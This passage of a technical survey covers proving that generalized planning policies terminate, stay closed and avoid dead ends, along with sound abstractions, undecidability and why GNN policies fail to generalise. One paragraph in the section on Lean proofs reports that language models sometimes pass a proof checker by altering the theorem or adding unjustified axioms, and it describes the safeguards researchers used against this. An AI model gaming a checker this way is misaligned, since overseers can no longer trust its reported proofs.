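The original algorithm uses only the fact that variables can't fall below zero. It would reject a policy whose only rule increases the number of delivered packages, even though that number can't exceed the total number of packages. Bonet observes that features that count objects also have an upper limit, which rules out runs in which such a feature rises infinitely often but falls only finitely often. A later version, Progress-Sieve, can also use upper limits.

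### What Sieve costs and how to avoid the cost

Sieve's running time is exponential in the number of features, because each additional feature doubles the number of nodes in the graph. The graph for clearing block A has 4 nodes, and the graph for the Delivery policy has 16. The language model's Driverlog policy from the previous section has 28 features, so its graph could have about 268 million nodes.

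*Expressing and Exploiting the Common Subgoal Structure of Classical Planning Domains* (Drexler, Seipp and Geffner, 2021) gives a test that needs less computation and works directly on the rules. The test deletes any rule that lowers a numerical feature no other remaining rule can raise, or that switches a Boolean feature no other remaining rule switches back. A further provision covers rules with mutually exclusive conditions. If every rule is deleted, the policy terminates. In the Delivery policy, the unloading rule is deleted first because no rule raises u. The loading rule is next because no remaining rule makes H false, and the two driving rules follow. A person can do this on paper, but the test is incomplete because rules may remain even when the policy terminates.

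Researchers have combined this kind of test with Sieve to check indexical policies, a richer class of policies. These have a finite set of modes, which serve as memory, and registers that point to particular objects. Registers complicate the analysis because a feature such as "the number of blocks above the block in the register" may change when the policy loads a different block, even though no block has moved. According to *Learning How to Search for Plans with Exponentially Less Space* (2026), any policy that the combined verifier accepts is acyclic on every task.

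### Stratified policies

Bonet and Geffner (2025) introduce a test that avoids the exponential graph and is simple enough to build into a learning program. It puts the features in an order where each one can be shown to stop changing eventually once the features before it have stopped.

The proof starts with monotone features. A feature is monotone in a set of rules if no rule in the set can raise it, or if none can lower it. Boolean features count as numbers, with false as 0 and true as 1. A monotone feature can change only finitely often, because it moves in one direction and has a limit.

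Other features become monotone once an earlier feature has settled. Whether feature f is monotone given feature g depends on the rules that can apply while g stays the same. To find these, first set aside every rule whose effect says that g rises or falls. The remaining rules form two groups, which may overlap:

- the context g = 0, with the rules whose conditions don't require g to be positive
- the context g > 0, with the rules whose conditions don't require g to be zero.

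Then f is monotone given g if it is monotone in each context. It may rise in one context and fall in the other, as long as it doesn't do both within the same context.

A policy is stratified if every rule forces some feature to change and the features can be ranked as follows. Features of rank 0 must be monotone in the whole policy, and every other feature must be monotone given some feature of lower rank.

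The two rules for clearing block A are stratified. No rule raises n, so n has rank 0. The pick-up rule lowers n, so it can be set aside. The remaining put-down rule can only make H false, so H is monotone given n and has rank 1. If the put-down rule contains n?, n can both rise and fall, and H can become either true or false. Neither feature then qualifies for rank 0, so no feature can be ranked.

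Every stratified policy terminates. To prove this, suppose one has an infinite run. Each move changes some feature and there are finitely many features, so at least one feature changes infinitely often. Since its values are bounded above and below, it must both rise and fall infinitely often. Among such features, choose one with the lowest rank and call it f.

The rank of f can't be 0, because a monotone feature doesn't both rise and fall. So f is monotone given some g of lower rank. By the choice of f, g changes only finitely often. After its last change, g stays at zero or at some positive value, and the run uses only rules from the matching context. In that context f can move in only one direction, which contradicts the assumption that it keeps rising and falling.

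### The Gripper policy, feature by feature

Bonet and Geffner illustrate the definition with Gripper, in which a robot with two grippers carries balls from room A to room B. The policy has three features: A is true when the robot is in room A, m is the number of balls it holds, and n is the number of balls in room A.

| Rule | Move | n | m | A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| r1: {n > 0} → {n decreases, m?} | pick up a ball in room A | falls | may change | same |
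| r2: {m > 0} → {m decreases} | drop a ball in room B | same | falls | same |
| r3: {A, m > 0} → {not A} | go to room B | same | same | becomes false |
| r4: {not A, m = 0} → {A} | go to room A | same | same | becomes true |

Every rule forces a change, so the policy meets the first requirement. Rule r1 changes n, r2 changes m, and r3 and r4 change A. The ranking order is n, m, A.

Only r1 changes n, and it lowers it. So n is monotone in the whole policy and has rank 0.

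The feature m is not monotone in the whole policy. Rule r2 lowers m, but the question mark in r1 allows m to rise, which happens when the robot picks up a ball. Because r1 always lowers n, we exclude it when we consider m given n. The other three rules don't mention n in their conditions, so both contexts are {r2, r3, r4}. Only r2 changes m in that set, and it lowers m, so m is monotone given n and has rank 1.

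The feature A also changes in both directions, since r3 makes it false and r4 makes it true. To consider A given m, set aside r2, which always lowers m. The rule r1 stays because its question mark allows m to keep its value. The condition of r3 requires m > 0 and that of r4 requires m = 0, so they fall into different contexts:

- For m = 0, the context is {r1, r4}, and A can only become true.
- For m > 0, the context is {r1, r3}, and A can only become false.

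So A is monotone given m and has rank 2, which completes the proof. Bonet and Geffner print {r1, r4} for both contexts, but their definition gives {r1, r3} for the context m > 0. The slip doesn't affect the conclusion, because A changes in only one direction in either set.

The proof shows that the robot eventually makes its last pick-up, because room A holds finitely many balls. After that it can only drop balls and walk, so it eventually makes its last drop. From then on, the number of balls it holds is fixed. It can walk only to room A if it holds none and only to room B if it holds some, so it can walk at most once more. The argument works for any number of balls and would work for any number of grippers.

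### Depending on several features at once

Sometimes one earlier feature isn't enough to determine which way another can change. Suppose that f may become true only when x and y are both zero or both positive, and may become false only when exactly one of them is zero. We then need to know whether each of x and y is zero to tell which way f can change. A policy is k-stratified if each feature is monotone given a set of at most k features of lower rank. Each combination of zero and positive values is a separate context, so k features give 2^k contexts, and the same termination argument applies.

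The test assigns ranks in stages. It first finds the monotone features, then the features that are monotone given those, and so on until every feature has a rank or a stage ranks no new features. With f features there are at most f stages, each with at most f features to test. Testing a feature involves roughly f^k sets of earlier features, with up to 2^k contexts for each set. The running time is exponential in k, but for a fixed k it grows only polynomially with the number of features and rules. For k = 1 and the 28 features of the Driverlog policy, the test examines fewer than 44,000 contexts, each with at most 22 rules.

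Bonet and Geffner say that a low k is usually enough, and GENEX uses k = 1. The features it adds together form a chain in which each feature is monotone given the one before.

### Policies that stop but fail the test

Some policies are structurally terminating but not k-stratified for any k. One can build an example from two copies of the nested loop, with the roles of x and y exchanged. A Boolean feature s, which no rule changes, determines which copy applies:

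- {not s, x > 0, y = 0} → {x decreases, y increases}
- {not s, y > 0} → {y decreases}
- {s, y > 0, x = 0} → {y decreases, x increases}
- {s, x > 0} → {x decreases}

Sieve accepts these rules. When s is false, it removes the edges that lower x and then those that lower y, and when s is true, it removes them in the opposite order. But stratification needs one ranking for the whole policy. Because y is monotone only given x when s is false, and x is monotone only given y when s is true, neither can come first in that ranking. Allowing more features in each set doesn't help.

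Other policies fail both tests even though they never loop in their intended domain. One example is the Spanner policy that Francès and colleagues' program learned. The rule that lets the man walk on does not force any feature to change. In Sieve's graph, this rule gives an edge from a node to itself that lowers no feature, so Sieve rejects the policy. The man cannot walk forever because the path is one-way, but that is a property of the domain and is not in the rules.

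The Towers of Hanoi shows a more basic limit of Sieve. In this puzzle, a player moves a stack of disks between three pegs without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. Bonet and Geffner give a policy with nine rules over four Boolean features that alternates between moving the smallest disk and making the only legal move with another disk. The policy solves all problems with an odd number of disks and a suitable choice of pegs, but Sieve has nothing to remove because the policy has no numerical features.

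Different rules would not solve the problem. A structurally terminating policy can never visit two states with the same feature values, because the rules would then allow the same sequence of changes to repeat forever. The number of combinations of feature values therefore limits the length of a run. Four Boolean features are too few for five disks, because they have only 16 combinations and the puzzle needs 31 moves. Numerical features allow longer runs, but if the number of values each can take grows at most linearly with the size of the instance, the number of combinations grows only polynomially, while a puzzle with d disks needs 2^d − 1 moves. So no policy for the whole class that uses such features can pass either test.

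A more powerful feature could remove this limit. If V is the exact number of moves still needed to reach the goal, the single rule {V > 0} → {V decreases} is stratified and solves any solvable problem. But computing V may be as hard as solving the problem, so Drexler, Seipp and Geffner use only features that a program can compute quickly. A termination proof is equally valid whether the features are quick or slow to compute, so it is not evidence that the rules contain much of the strategy.

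### When the amounts of change are known

Sieve does not use the amount by which a feature changes, even when the domain fixes it. For instance, picking up a block above A always lowers n by exactly one. *Hierarchical Decompositions and Termination Analysis for Generalized Planning* (Srivastava, 2022) studies tests that use these amounts. Its policies are graphs, called controllers, whose nodes serve as memory and whose edges raise or lower variables by fixed amounts.

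Suppose a controller repeats a loop that lowers x by one twice and then raises it by one. Each round lowers x by one overall, so the controller must stop. If x starts at 5, it stops in the fifth round, when x reaches 0 and can't fall again. Sieve can't show this because the loop also contains an edge that raises x, and Sieve doesn't distinguish a rise of one from a rise of two, which would cancel both falls.

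Using exact amounts makes it possible to prove that more policies terminate, but no algorithm can decide termination for every policy. Controllers that change variables by fixed amounts can simulate any Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer. An algorithm that always decided whether such a controller terminates would therefore solve the halting problem, which is impossible. This doesn't contradict Sieve's completeness, which applies to changes of unknown size. Termination on a single planning instance can still be decided, because a program can in principle list all the states and look for a loop.

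Sieve remains sound when the amounts are fixed, because a policy that stops for all possible amounts also stops for any particular ones. To prove that more policies stop, Srivastava extended the test to create GenSieve, which uses the net change along a whole path instead of the change on each edge.

Loops can contain other loops, so there are infinitely many possible paths to check. GenSieve removes a node from each component, splits what is left into smaller components, and repeats this until no loops remain. This gives a finite hierarchy of loops. The algorithm then calculates the net change in the variables along the basic paths at each level. If every such path lowers some variable overall, and no other path in the hierarchy raises that variable overall, the controller terminates. If not, GenSieve removes edges that the controller can use only finitely often and tries again. When it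 can make no further progress, it returns "unknown".

Srivastava tested GenSieve on randomly generated controllers. The paper presents examples with 4 to 10 memory nodes that GenSieve could prove terminating, in two to three seconds at most, but Sieve could not. The paper does not report what share of terminating controllers GenSieve recognises, so the examples do not show how far it extends Sieve. GenSieve's worst-case running time is exponential in the size of the largest graph at any level of the hierarchy.

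The answer can also depend on which nodes GenSieve removes. For one controller with six memory nodes, it returned "terminating" with one choice and "unknown" with another. Trying every choice would make the test stronger, but the number of choices is exponential, and the test would still miss some terminating controllers.

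## Proving that a rule-based policy never gets stuck or reaches a dead end

A policy that terminates may still stop in a state that isn't a goal. To prove that it solves a class of instances Q, one also has to show that it is closed, meaning it has a permitted move in every alive state it reaches, and safe, meaning it never reaches a dead end. Sieve and stratification can't establish either property because they use only the rules, and both properties depend on the actions in the domain and on which states can occur.

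### The same rules in different domains

The rules for clearing block A are {not H, n > 0} → {H, n decreases} and {H} → {not H}. Suppose the gripper had to recharge after every lift. Recharging changes neither H nor n, so neither rule would allow it. The policy would still terminate, but it would no longer be closed, because it would get stuck after putting down the first block even though the goal would still be reachable.

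Safety can fail in the same way. In their tutorial, Geffner and Bonet give a policy for a robot that collects rewards on a grid. The robot moves closer to the nearest reward until it reaches it, then picks it up. They describe this policy as safe, closed and acyclic. But if every cell collapsed as soon as the robot left it, the same policy could lead to a dead end, because the robot might cut itself off from the remaining rewards even when another route would have let it collect them all.

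### Clearing block A, case by case

A proof for the two Blocksworld rules has to start from facts about the states that can occur:

- There are finitely many blocks, and no block is above itself.
- A block rests on the table or on one other block, unless the gripper holds it. At most one block rests directly on any other.
- The gripper holds at most one block, and that block has nothing on it.
- A block is clear exactly when nothing is on it and the gripper isn't holding it.

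These facts are true at the start of every intended instance, and all four actions preserve them. For example, stacking can't put a block above itself, because the gripper must be holding the block it stacks, and a held block has nothing on it. So the facts are true in every reachable state.

Now take any such state in which A is not clear. There are three cases.

**The gripper is empty.** Since A is not clear, some block is on it, so n is positive. The tower above A has a top block, because there are finitely many blocks and none is above itself. That block is clear, so the gripper can unstack it. This makes H true and lowers n by one, which the pick-up rule allows.

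**The gripper holds a block other than A.** It can put the block on the table, because that action only requires the gripper to be holding the block. This makes H false and leaves n unchanged, since the block isn't above A either in the gripper or on the table. The put-down rule permits this move.

**The gripper holds A.** The policy never picks A up, but an instance may start with A in the gripper. Nothing is on A, so n is 0. The gripper can put A on the table, which makes H false and leaves n at 0, so the put-down rule permits the move. A is then clear, and the policy has reached the goal. If the put-down rule also required n > 0, as some versions do, the policy would be stuck here.

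The policy is therefore closed. Closedness and termination together imply safety. From any state where the four facts are true, the policy always has a move until A is clear, and its rules prevent it from running forever. So it reaches the goal from every such state, and none of these states is a dead end.

### Three blocks in a circle

Suppose an instance starts with A on B, B on C and C on A, and with an empty gripper. The domain description doesn't forbid this. A is not clear and n is positive, so the pick-up rule's condition is true. But no block is clear, so the gripper can't lift any of them. The proof fails at the step that climbs from A to the top block, because here the climb goes from A to C to B and back to A. No action can break the circle, so no policy could solve this instance.

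The proof therefore covers only instances that satisfy the four facts, which the planning domain does not include. The ban on circles is the hardest to add. A sentence in first-order logic can rule out circles of a particular length, such as three blocks, but no single sentence rules out circles of every length. Geffner and Bonet conclude that, without a specification of the intended states, a program has to learn a policy from examples instead of deriving it from a specification, so they say that correctness on all of Q isn't guaranteed.

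Stronger logics can express the ban on circles. *A Syntactic Approach to Computing Complete and Sound Abstraction in the Situation Calculus* (Fang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) gives six constraints for Blocksworld, using transitive closure, an operation that turns "on" into "above" by following it through any number of steps. But it defines "above" as reachable through zero or more steps and different from the starting block. Under this definition no block is ever above itself, even in a circle, so the constraint meant to forbid circles has no effect. The circle of A, B and C satisfies all six constraints as printed. Defining "above" as reachable through one or more steps would fix the problem. A theorem prover wouldn't find such an error by itself, because it takes the constraints as given.

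Stein and colleagues used a language model to write general strategies and proofs in Lean. They treat the description of Q as part of the problem because, in their view, a user who wants a general plan naturally has to say which instances it should solve. Lean's logic can express reachability directly, so banning circles takes one line. For Spanner, their constraints include a path without loops, nuts that all start loose, and at least as many spanners as nuts. Without the last constraint, some instances would have no solution and the theorem would be false.

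They based the constraints on problem generators, example problems and existing descriptions of the domains. They left out two domains, Minigrid and Visitall, because specifying which instances are solvable wasn't straightforward. So people can describe Q for many standard domains, but each domain needs its own description, and a proof relies on that description being accurate.

### Sound abstractions

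Another approach is to prove that a simplified model is faithful to the domain, which makes it a sound abstraction. Any solution to the model then works in every instance it represents.

For clearing block A, the model has only the variables H and n and two abstract actions. "Pick above" requires H to be false and n to be positive, and it makes H true and lowers n. "Put aside" requires H to be true and makes it false. These actions look just like the policy's rules, but an abstract action is faithful only if a move of its kind exists whenever its precondition is true. This is a stronger assumption than a rule needs, because a rule only permits such a move if one exists.

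Cui, Kuang and Liu (2022), in *Automatic Verification of Sound Abstractions for Generalized Planning*, give conditions that are enough to make an abstraction sound. In simplified form, they are:

1. The model's initial description is true at the start of every instance.
2. The precondition of each abstract action is true exactly when the real domain allows some way of carrying the action out.
3. Every way of carrying out an abstract action changes the variables as the model specifies.
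4. Whenever the model's goal is true, the real goal is true.

The second condition serves the same purpose as the closedness proof. For "pick above", it requires that the gripper can lift some block above A whenever it is empty and n is positive, which again depends on the tower having a top. Once someone has established these conditions, a solver can work on the small model alone. *Generalized Planning* (2019) notes that a policy that solves the abstract problem also solves each concrete problem, provided that it terminates there. Sieve can often prove termination.

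Programs can also learn abstractions from sample instances, but Cui and colleagues point out that these abstractions are guaranteed to be sound only on the samples, because the learner compares the abstract actions with the moves it has seen. Suppose a truck can hold five packages and no sample contains more than five. An abstract action "load a package" would then be possible in every sampled state where a package is waiting, but in a larger instance it would fail once the truck was full.

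One response is to identify instances on which a given abstraction is sound. Cui and colleagues report that Bonet, Fuentetaja and others showed in 2019 how to compute first-order formulas that define a set of such instances. But this set may not include every instance in the Q that a user cares about.

### Checking soundness with a theorem prover

Cui and colleagues wrote a program that turns the four conditions into logical formulas and passes them to Z3, an automatic solver. To do this, they had to deal with three difficulties.

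The conditions apply to every reachable state, but reachability is hard to express. The program instead considers all states that satisfy constraints the user supplies. If every reachable state satisfies these constraints, a proof for all the states that satisfy them also covers the reachable ones.

The conditions also concern states after an action, but the solver needs statements about a single state. The program therefore rewrites each statement about the later state as one about the earlier state, a technique called regression. For example, after the gripper unstacks D from C, x is on y exactly when x was on y before and (x, y) is not (D, C).

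Finally, first-order provers can't count, so the program replaces "n falls by one" with the statement that exactly one block has stopped being above A and no block has started to be above A. It treats "above" as a new relation and adds axioms intended to make that relation behave like the transitive closure of "on".

The method requires each abstract action to have a single outcome, and its implementation in the real domain can't contain loops. In the experiments, numbers could change only by one. Cui and colleagues tested seven problems:

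| Problem | Task | Source of the abstraction | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| ClearA | clear block A | earlier work on learning | 4.2 |
| OnAB | put A on B, starting from different towers | earlier work on learning | 10.2 |
| Gripper | move all balls to the other room | earlier work on learning | 7.0 |
| Logistics | deliver goods with one vehicle | written by hand | 6.0 |
| GetLast | go through a linked list to the end | written by hand | 3.5 |
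| FindA | find an element in a linked list | written by hand | 3.5 |
| Corner | reach the corner of a grid | written by hand | 3.6 |

The program verified all seven. The three abstractions from earlier work show that one program can learn an abstraction from samples and another can then prove it sound on an infinite class.

The class for ClearA is narrower than the one in the proof by hand. A starts on the table with at least one block above it, the gripper starts empty, and the only actions are unstacking a block and moving a held block to the table. The gripper can therefore never hold A. In ordinary Blocksworld, the gripper can hold A. When it does, n is 0 but A is not clear, so the fourth condition would fail for this model.

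The conditions are sufficient but not necessary, so an abstraction can fail the check and still be sound. No checks failed in the experiment, so the results don't show how often the program would reject a sound abstraction. Stein and colleagues describe a later version of this work (2023) as successful only on simple domains or restricted sets of instances.

### Counting interchangeable objects

For some domains, a program can construct an abstraction that is guaranteed to be sound, so nobody has to check it afterwards. *An Automatic Sound and Complete Abstraction Method for Generalized Planning with Baggable Types* (Dong, Shi and colleagues, 2025) presents a method that does this by counting objects that differ only in name. In Gripper, for example, all the balls that are in room A and belong in room B are interchangeable. The method replaces each such group, called a bag, with a counter.

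A type of object is baggable if it meets two requirements. First, no relation or action can involve two objects of that type. Second, the relations that involve the type must fall into groups such that each object always satisfies exactly one fact from each group. A ball meets the second requirement because it is always either in one room or in one gripper. Blocks fail the first because "on" relates two blocks, so the method does not apply to Blocksworld.

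The guarantee also requires every action to be atomic, which ensures that no action changes a counter by more than one. When a gripper carries a ball, the method counts the two as a pair. An action that changes properties of both the ball and the gripper must then also change whether the gripper carries the ball, as picking up and dropping do. Any action that involves only one baggable type is automatically atomic.

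If a domain meets these conditions, the abstraction built from one instance is sound and complete for every instance with the same bags, of any size. Completeness means that the abstraction loses no solutions. A plan solves the abstract problem if and only if its translation solves every instance in this class. The class is infinite but smaller than the usual Q, because only the number of baggable objects can vary. For example, a solution for two rooms works for any number of balls, but not for three rooms.

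Dong and colleagues tested nine domains. Building the abstractions took less than seven seconds on average, even in a domain whose instances had about 280 million possible actions. Solving them was much harder, and the solver found solutions in three domains, Gripper, Ferry and TyreWorld. It solved a Ferry problem with two locations in about eight milliseconds but ran out of memory on one with six. In the other six domains, it exceeded the limit of 30 minutes or 8 gigabytes of memory.

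### Achieving goals one at a time

In *Satisficing and Optimal Generalised Planning via Goal Regression (Extended Version)*, Chen, Hofmann and colleagues (2025) prove a guarantee about the learning process. Their program, Moose, takes the goals of each training problem one at a time and finds a shortest plan for each. It then works backwards through the plan to find which facts each step needs.

In one example, a robot and a dog are in the kitchen, and the robot has to fetch a cake from the backyard. The last of the plan's four actions puts the cake down in the kitchen, which requires the robot to be there and holding the cake. The dog is irrelevant, so Moose leaves it out. Moose then replaces the names with variables to get the rule that if the robot is at a place and holds an object that belongs there, it should put the object down. Going back another step gives a rule for when the robot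 holds the object somewhere else, and the whole plan gives four rules. When several rules apply, Moose uses one that needs the fewest actions to achieve its goal.

The guarantee depends on a property called true goal independence. A problem has it if one can take the goals in any order, follow any shortest plan for each in turn, and end with all of them achieved. These plans must also have a maximum length C that holds across the whole class. Chen and colleagues prove that, under these conditions, some finite training set lets Moose learn a program that solves every problem in the class. Ignoring object names, there are only finitely many plans of length C or less, so a large enough training set can include them all.

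The training set may have to be enormous. For a domain with no named constants, the proof bounds the number of training problems by

pM^M × Σ (a(kN + M)^N)^k, with k running from 0 to C,

where a is the number of actions, p is the number of relations, and N and M are the largest numbers of objects that an action and a relation can involve. The domain with the cake has three actions and four relations, and N and M are both 2. For plans of at most four actions, the formula gives about 130 billion problems. This is an upper bound, and Moose learned useful programs from far fewer.

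The limit on plan length excludes some simple classes, such as clearing block A. This class has only one goal, so the order of goals doesn't matter. But a shortest plan for a tower with k blocks above A has 2k − 1 actions, and no constant C bounds this for every k. The theorem therefore doesn't apply to the class, even though two general rules solve it.

Full Blocksworld also lacks goal independence. Suppose the goals are A on B and B on C, and all three blocks start on the table. If the gripper first puts A on B, it must take A off again to move B, which undoes the first goal. Chen and colleagues tested how often a planner succeeds when it takes the goals in a random order, using 38 domains from planning competitions. The planner produced 1,184 plans within the time and memory limits, of which 590 were valid. In 13 domains every plan was valid, which suggests but doesn't prove that these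 domains have goal independence. In Blocksworld, none of the 35 plans was valid.

The theorem also gives no practical way to tell whether a given training set is sufficient. In Logistics, all 58 plans in the random-order test were valid. But when Chen and colleagues trained Moose five times on a version of Logistics with its own training and test problems, two of the five programs failed on a test problem.

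### Why no algorithm can check every policy

These methods all cover restricted cases because no algorithm can decide in general whether a policy terminates when its counters rise or fall by exactly one. Nor can any algorithm decide in general whether Dong and colleagues' abstract problems, which use such counters, have a solution.

A policy can in principle be checked completely on any single planning instance, but no algorithm can always decide whether a policy solves an infinite class of instances Q. Suppose a domain simulates a particular computer program. The objects are memory cells, each action carries out one step of the program, and the goal is to reach the last cell. The program keeps a growing record of its work, so it fills any memory unless it halts first. A policy that permits every move then solves all instances, with any number of cells, if and only if the program never halts.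 An algorithm that could always decide whether a policy solves Q would therefore solve the halting problem, which is impossible.

A computer that checks the instances of Q one after another will eventually find a failure if the policy is wrong. If the policy is right, this search never ends, so only a proof can show that the policy is correct. Such proofs are possible for particular policies, as clearing block A shows, but undecidability means that no method can find the answer in every case.

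### Proofs written by a language model

Since no algorithm can find every proof, one option is to have a language model search for proofs and a reliable proof checker verify them. Stein and colleagues did this with GPT-5.6-Sol and Lean. For each domain, the model had to prove that whenever the initial state and goal satisfy the constraints, the program returns a list of actions that the domain allows in that order and that leads to a goal state. This covers closedness, safety and termination at once, because the list is finite and leads to the goal.

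Stein and colleagues first had the model write each proof as a whole, with up to six rounds of corrections. This worked in seven of the 13 domains. In the other six, the model output a message that the proof was too complex to write at once. They then had it sketch the proof as a series of smaller statements and prove these separately, which worked in five. The total time for program and proof ranged from nine minutes for Heavy to 54 minutes for Rovers.

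Spanner took 49 minutes in total, and its proof alone took 36 exchanges with the model. This result matters for safety because Spanner has dead ends, so the proof has to show that the man never leaves behind a spanner he will need.

Language models sometimes get Lean to accept code that doesn't prove the intended theorem, for instance by changing the statement or adding an unjustified axiom. Stein and colleagues therefore rejected any code that altered how Lean reads later code. They also checked that the final theorem matched the original wording exactly and that its proof used only Lean's standard axioms. They then rebuilt each proof from scratch and checked it again with a separate program.

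Some parts still require trust. An ordinary program translates the planning domain into Lean, and the proof that the translation is faithful is on paper. People wrote the constraints on valid instances, along with facts that stay true throughout a run, such as that every nut is either loose or tightened. Lean checked these facts, because the model had to prove that every action preserves them, but it can't check whether the constraints describe the instances people intended.

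Stein and colleagues say that, to their knowledge, nobody had automatically proved general plans correct on this scale before. They mention earlier work in Isabelle, another proof assistant, but it verified planning algorithms and a program that checks individual plans.

Their Lean programs compute one complete plan from the initial state and the goal. A rule-based policy may permit several moves in the same state, so a Lean proof for it would have to cover every run the rules allow, as the proof for block A does.

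## How neural general policies work and where they fail to generalise

The proofs in the last two sections start from a short list of features and rules, which a neural policy doesn't have. Instead, it scores every state it could move to next and picks the one with the best score. Researchers judge these policies mainly by coverage, which varies widely between domains. They have traced several failures to specific causes, one of which also limits rule-based policies.

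### From a list of facts to a move

In 2022, Ståhlberg and colleagues used a relational GNN, a graph neural network whose input is the list of facts that are true in a state. The list also contains the goal facts under separate names. The network turns this list into a score V as follows:

1. It gives every object a vector, here a list of 64 numbers, which at first carries no information about the state.
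2. For each fact, a small network takes the vectors of the objects in that fact and returns a message for each of them. Each relation has its own small network, so there is one for "on", one for "clear" and so on.
3. For each object, it merges the incoming messages by keeping roughly the largest value in each position. Another small network then computes the object's new vector from the old one and the merged message.
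4. It repeats steps 2 and 3 for a fixed number of rounds, or layers. This network had 30.
5. It passes each final vector through a further small network, adds up the results and converts the sum into a single number, V.

A program computes a learned value, V, for every neighbouring state and moves to the one with the lowest V. Training pushes a state's V to lie between the length of the shortest plan from that state and twice that length.

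Suppose D is on C, C is on B and B is on A, and the goal is to clear A. The first layer updates D's vector using the fact that D is clear. The second layer passes this information to C's vector, because D is on C. The third layer passes it to B's vector and the fourth to A's, which can then reflect that the top of the tower is three blocks up.

Once the gripper has lifted D, it can put D on the table, which leaves the goal three moves away, or back on C, which leaves it five moves away. If V is accurate enough to rank the two states correctly, the policy chooses the table.

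### No rules to run the proofs on

Sieve and stratification need features that count in whole numbers, and rules that specify which way each feature changes. The network has 64 fractional numbers per object, none with an assigned meaning, and any of them may change with every move. *Learning General Optimal Policies with Graph Neural Networks* (Ståhlberg, Bonet and Geffner, 2021) reports that the features its networks learned correspond closely to those in formulas written by hand. This helps to explain why the networks succeed, but it doesn't provide rules from which a proof can start.

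One could try to use V itself as the feature. Suppose V is never negative and every non-goal state has a neighbour whose V is lower by at least 1. Then a run that starts at V = 20 reaches a goal within 20 moves, so the policy is correct. In 2022, Ståhlberg and colleagues trained their network towards this condition by penalising it for every training state that has no such neighbour. But the training states come from small instances, and training reduces the penalty but may not bring it to zero. A proof would have to show that the condition holds for every state of every instance in Q, by reasoning about thousands of learned weights.

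Neural policies also differ from rule-based ones in which correctness condition is hard to prove. A policy that moves to the neighbour with the lowest V is automatically closed, because it always has a move in an alive state. Proving that a rule-based policy is closed took a case-by-case argument about the domain. Acyclicity is harder to prove for the neural policy, whereas a program can often establish it for a rule-based policy from the rules alone. Two neighbouring states may each have the lowest V among the other's neighbours, and the neural policy then moves back and forth between them forever.

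Most experiments therefore forbid revisiting states. The program records the states it has visited and moves to the best unvisited neighbour. Every run on a finite instance must then end, but it may end in a non-goal state whose neighbours have all been visited. The policy is acyclic but no longer guaranteed to be closed, and its next move depends on the states already visited as well as the current one.

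### What the early policies solved

The 2022 study tested its policies with and without this ban. The table gives the number of instances they solved.

| Domain | Test instances | Solved with ban | Solved without ban |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Delivery | 15 | 15 | 15 |
| Gripper | 16 | 16 | 16 |
| Miconic | 120 | 120 | 120 |
| Visitall | 14 | 14 | 11 |
| Spanner, without dead ends | 41 | 30 | 24 |
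| Reward | 15 | 11 | 3 |
| Logistics | 28 | 17 | 0 |
| Total | 269 | 243 | 209 |

Miconic, a domain about a lift, inflates the totals because it supplies almost half of the instances. Excluding Miconic, coverage is 83 per cent with the ban and 60 per cent without it. The results also provide little evidence about safety, because none of the eight domains has dead ends. In this version of Spanner, the man can walk back for a spanner he has missed.

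In the first four domains, the policies generalised well and never revisited a state. The Blocksworld policy was trained on instances with four to seven blocks and solved instances with up to 17. In Logistics, however, the policy seems to have relied heavily on the ban on revisiting states. Its plans were almost ten times as long as the shortest plans in the instances where Ståhlberg and colleagues could compute those.

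*Learning General Policies with Policy Gradient Methods* (Ståhlberg, Bonet and Geffner, 2025; first presented in 2023) used actor-critic training. One part of the network, the actor, gives each neighbouring state a probability. Another part, the critic, estimates how many moves the actor will need, and training uses these estimates to adjust the actor. Two versions of the method solved 192 and 193 of 220 test instances with the ban. When the program instead drew its moves at random from the actor's probabilities, without a ban, they solved 179 and 173. Logistics was again a weak point, where they solved 17 and 8 of 22 instances with the ban, and 3 and none without it.

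ASNets, the 2019 architecture from the first section, alternates between layers for actions and layers for facts. An action layer computes a vector for each possible action from the facts that the action needs or changes, and a fact layer computes a vector for each fact from the actions that need or change it. The last layer gives each action a probability. Actions of the same type share weights, so the network can be applied to instances of any size. ASNets have few layers, so their input also includes information from a planning heuristic. Ståhlberg and colleagues count ASNets among the approaches that do not achieve nearly perfect general policies.

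### Why Logistics needs a third variable

In the Logistics domain, trucks stay within their own city. When a truck reaches the airport with a package, it should unload the package if the destination is the airport or is in another city. The policy therefore has to determine whether the truck is in the package's destination city.

If each city is a single location, the condition for a package p and a city c is:

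- c is the destination of p, and there is a truck t such that p is in t and t is at c.

This condition needs three variables at once (p, t and c). A formula in two-variable logic can reuse a variable, so it can express "p is in some t, and t is at some place". But the place also needs a variable, and only p is available. Once p stands for the place, it no longer refers to the package, so the formula can't check whether the place is the package's destination.

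*Symmetries and Expressive Requirements for Learning General Policies* (Drexler, Ståhlberg and colleagues, 2024) gives a pair of states that differ in this way. Two cities each have one truck and one aeroplane. Package 1 must go to city 1 and package 2 to city 2. In one state, each package is in the truck in its destination city, so two unloading actions reach the goal. In the other state, the packages have swapped trucks, and the shortest plan has eight actions. A standard GNN gives both states the same V.

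The error is harmless in this example because unloading is the right first move in both states. But in a city with several locations, the same error can make the policy unload a package at the airport when the truck should drive it to its destination.

### The colouring test

Colour refinement is a simple procedure that can show which states a standard GNN cannot distinguish. Each state is represented as a graph, and nodes of the same kind start with the same colour. In each round, two nodes keep the same colour only if they already shared a colour and have the same number of neighbours of each colour. The procedure stops when a round makes no new distinctions. If two states end up with the same number of nodes of each colour, no standard GNN can distinguish them, and neither can any formula in C2.

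In both states of the Logistics example, each package is in a truck, each truck is in a city, and each city is the destination of one package, so the colours match.

Blocksworld has a similar problem. Suppose the goal is to have A on B and C on D. One state satisfies this goal, and a second state has A on D and C on B. If we draw a graph of only the "on" facts and the goal facts, the first state gives two rings of six nodes and the second gives one ring of 12. The surroundings of each node look the same in both graphs, so a GNN can't tell which state satisfies the goal. Labelling each goal fact as true or false in the current state solves this, because both goal facts are true in the first state and false in the second.

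Drexler and colleagues ran the test on all reachable states of small instances from 18 domains. In 11 domains, colour refinement separated every pair of states that differ in more than the names of their objects. With the labels for goal facts, it did so in 12. In Barman, Grid, Logistics and Satellite, colour refinement still failed to separate some states that are at different distances from the goal. A stronger procedure, which colours pairs of nodes and matches three-variable logic in expressive power, made every necessary distinction in all 18 domains.

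A domain that passes this test on small instances may still need a third variable in larger ones. Rovers, a domain in which vehicles collect samples on another planet, passed the test, although earlier work had argued that it needs three variables because each rover has its own map of passable routes. Failing the test is not conclusive either, because a network that can't compute the shortest distance to the goal may still represent a policy that takes longer routes.

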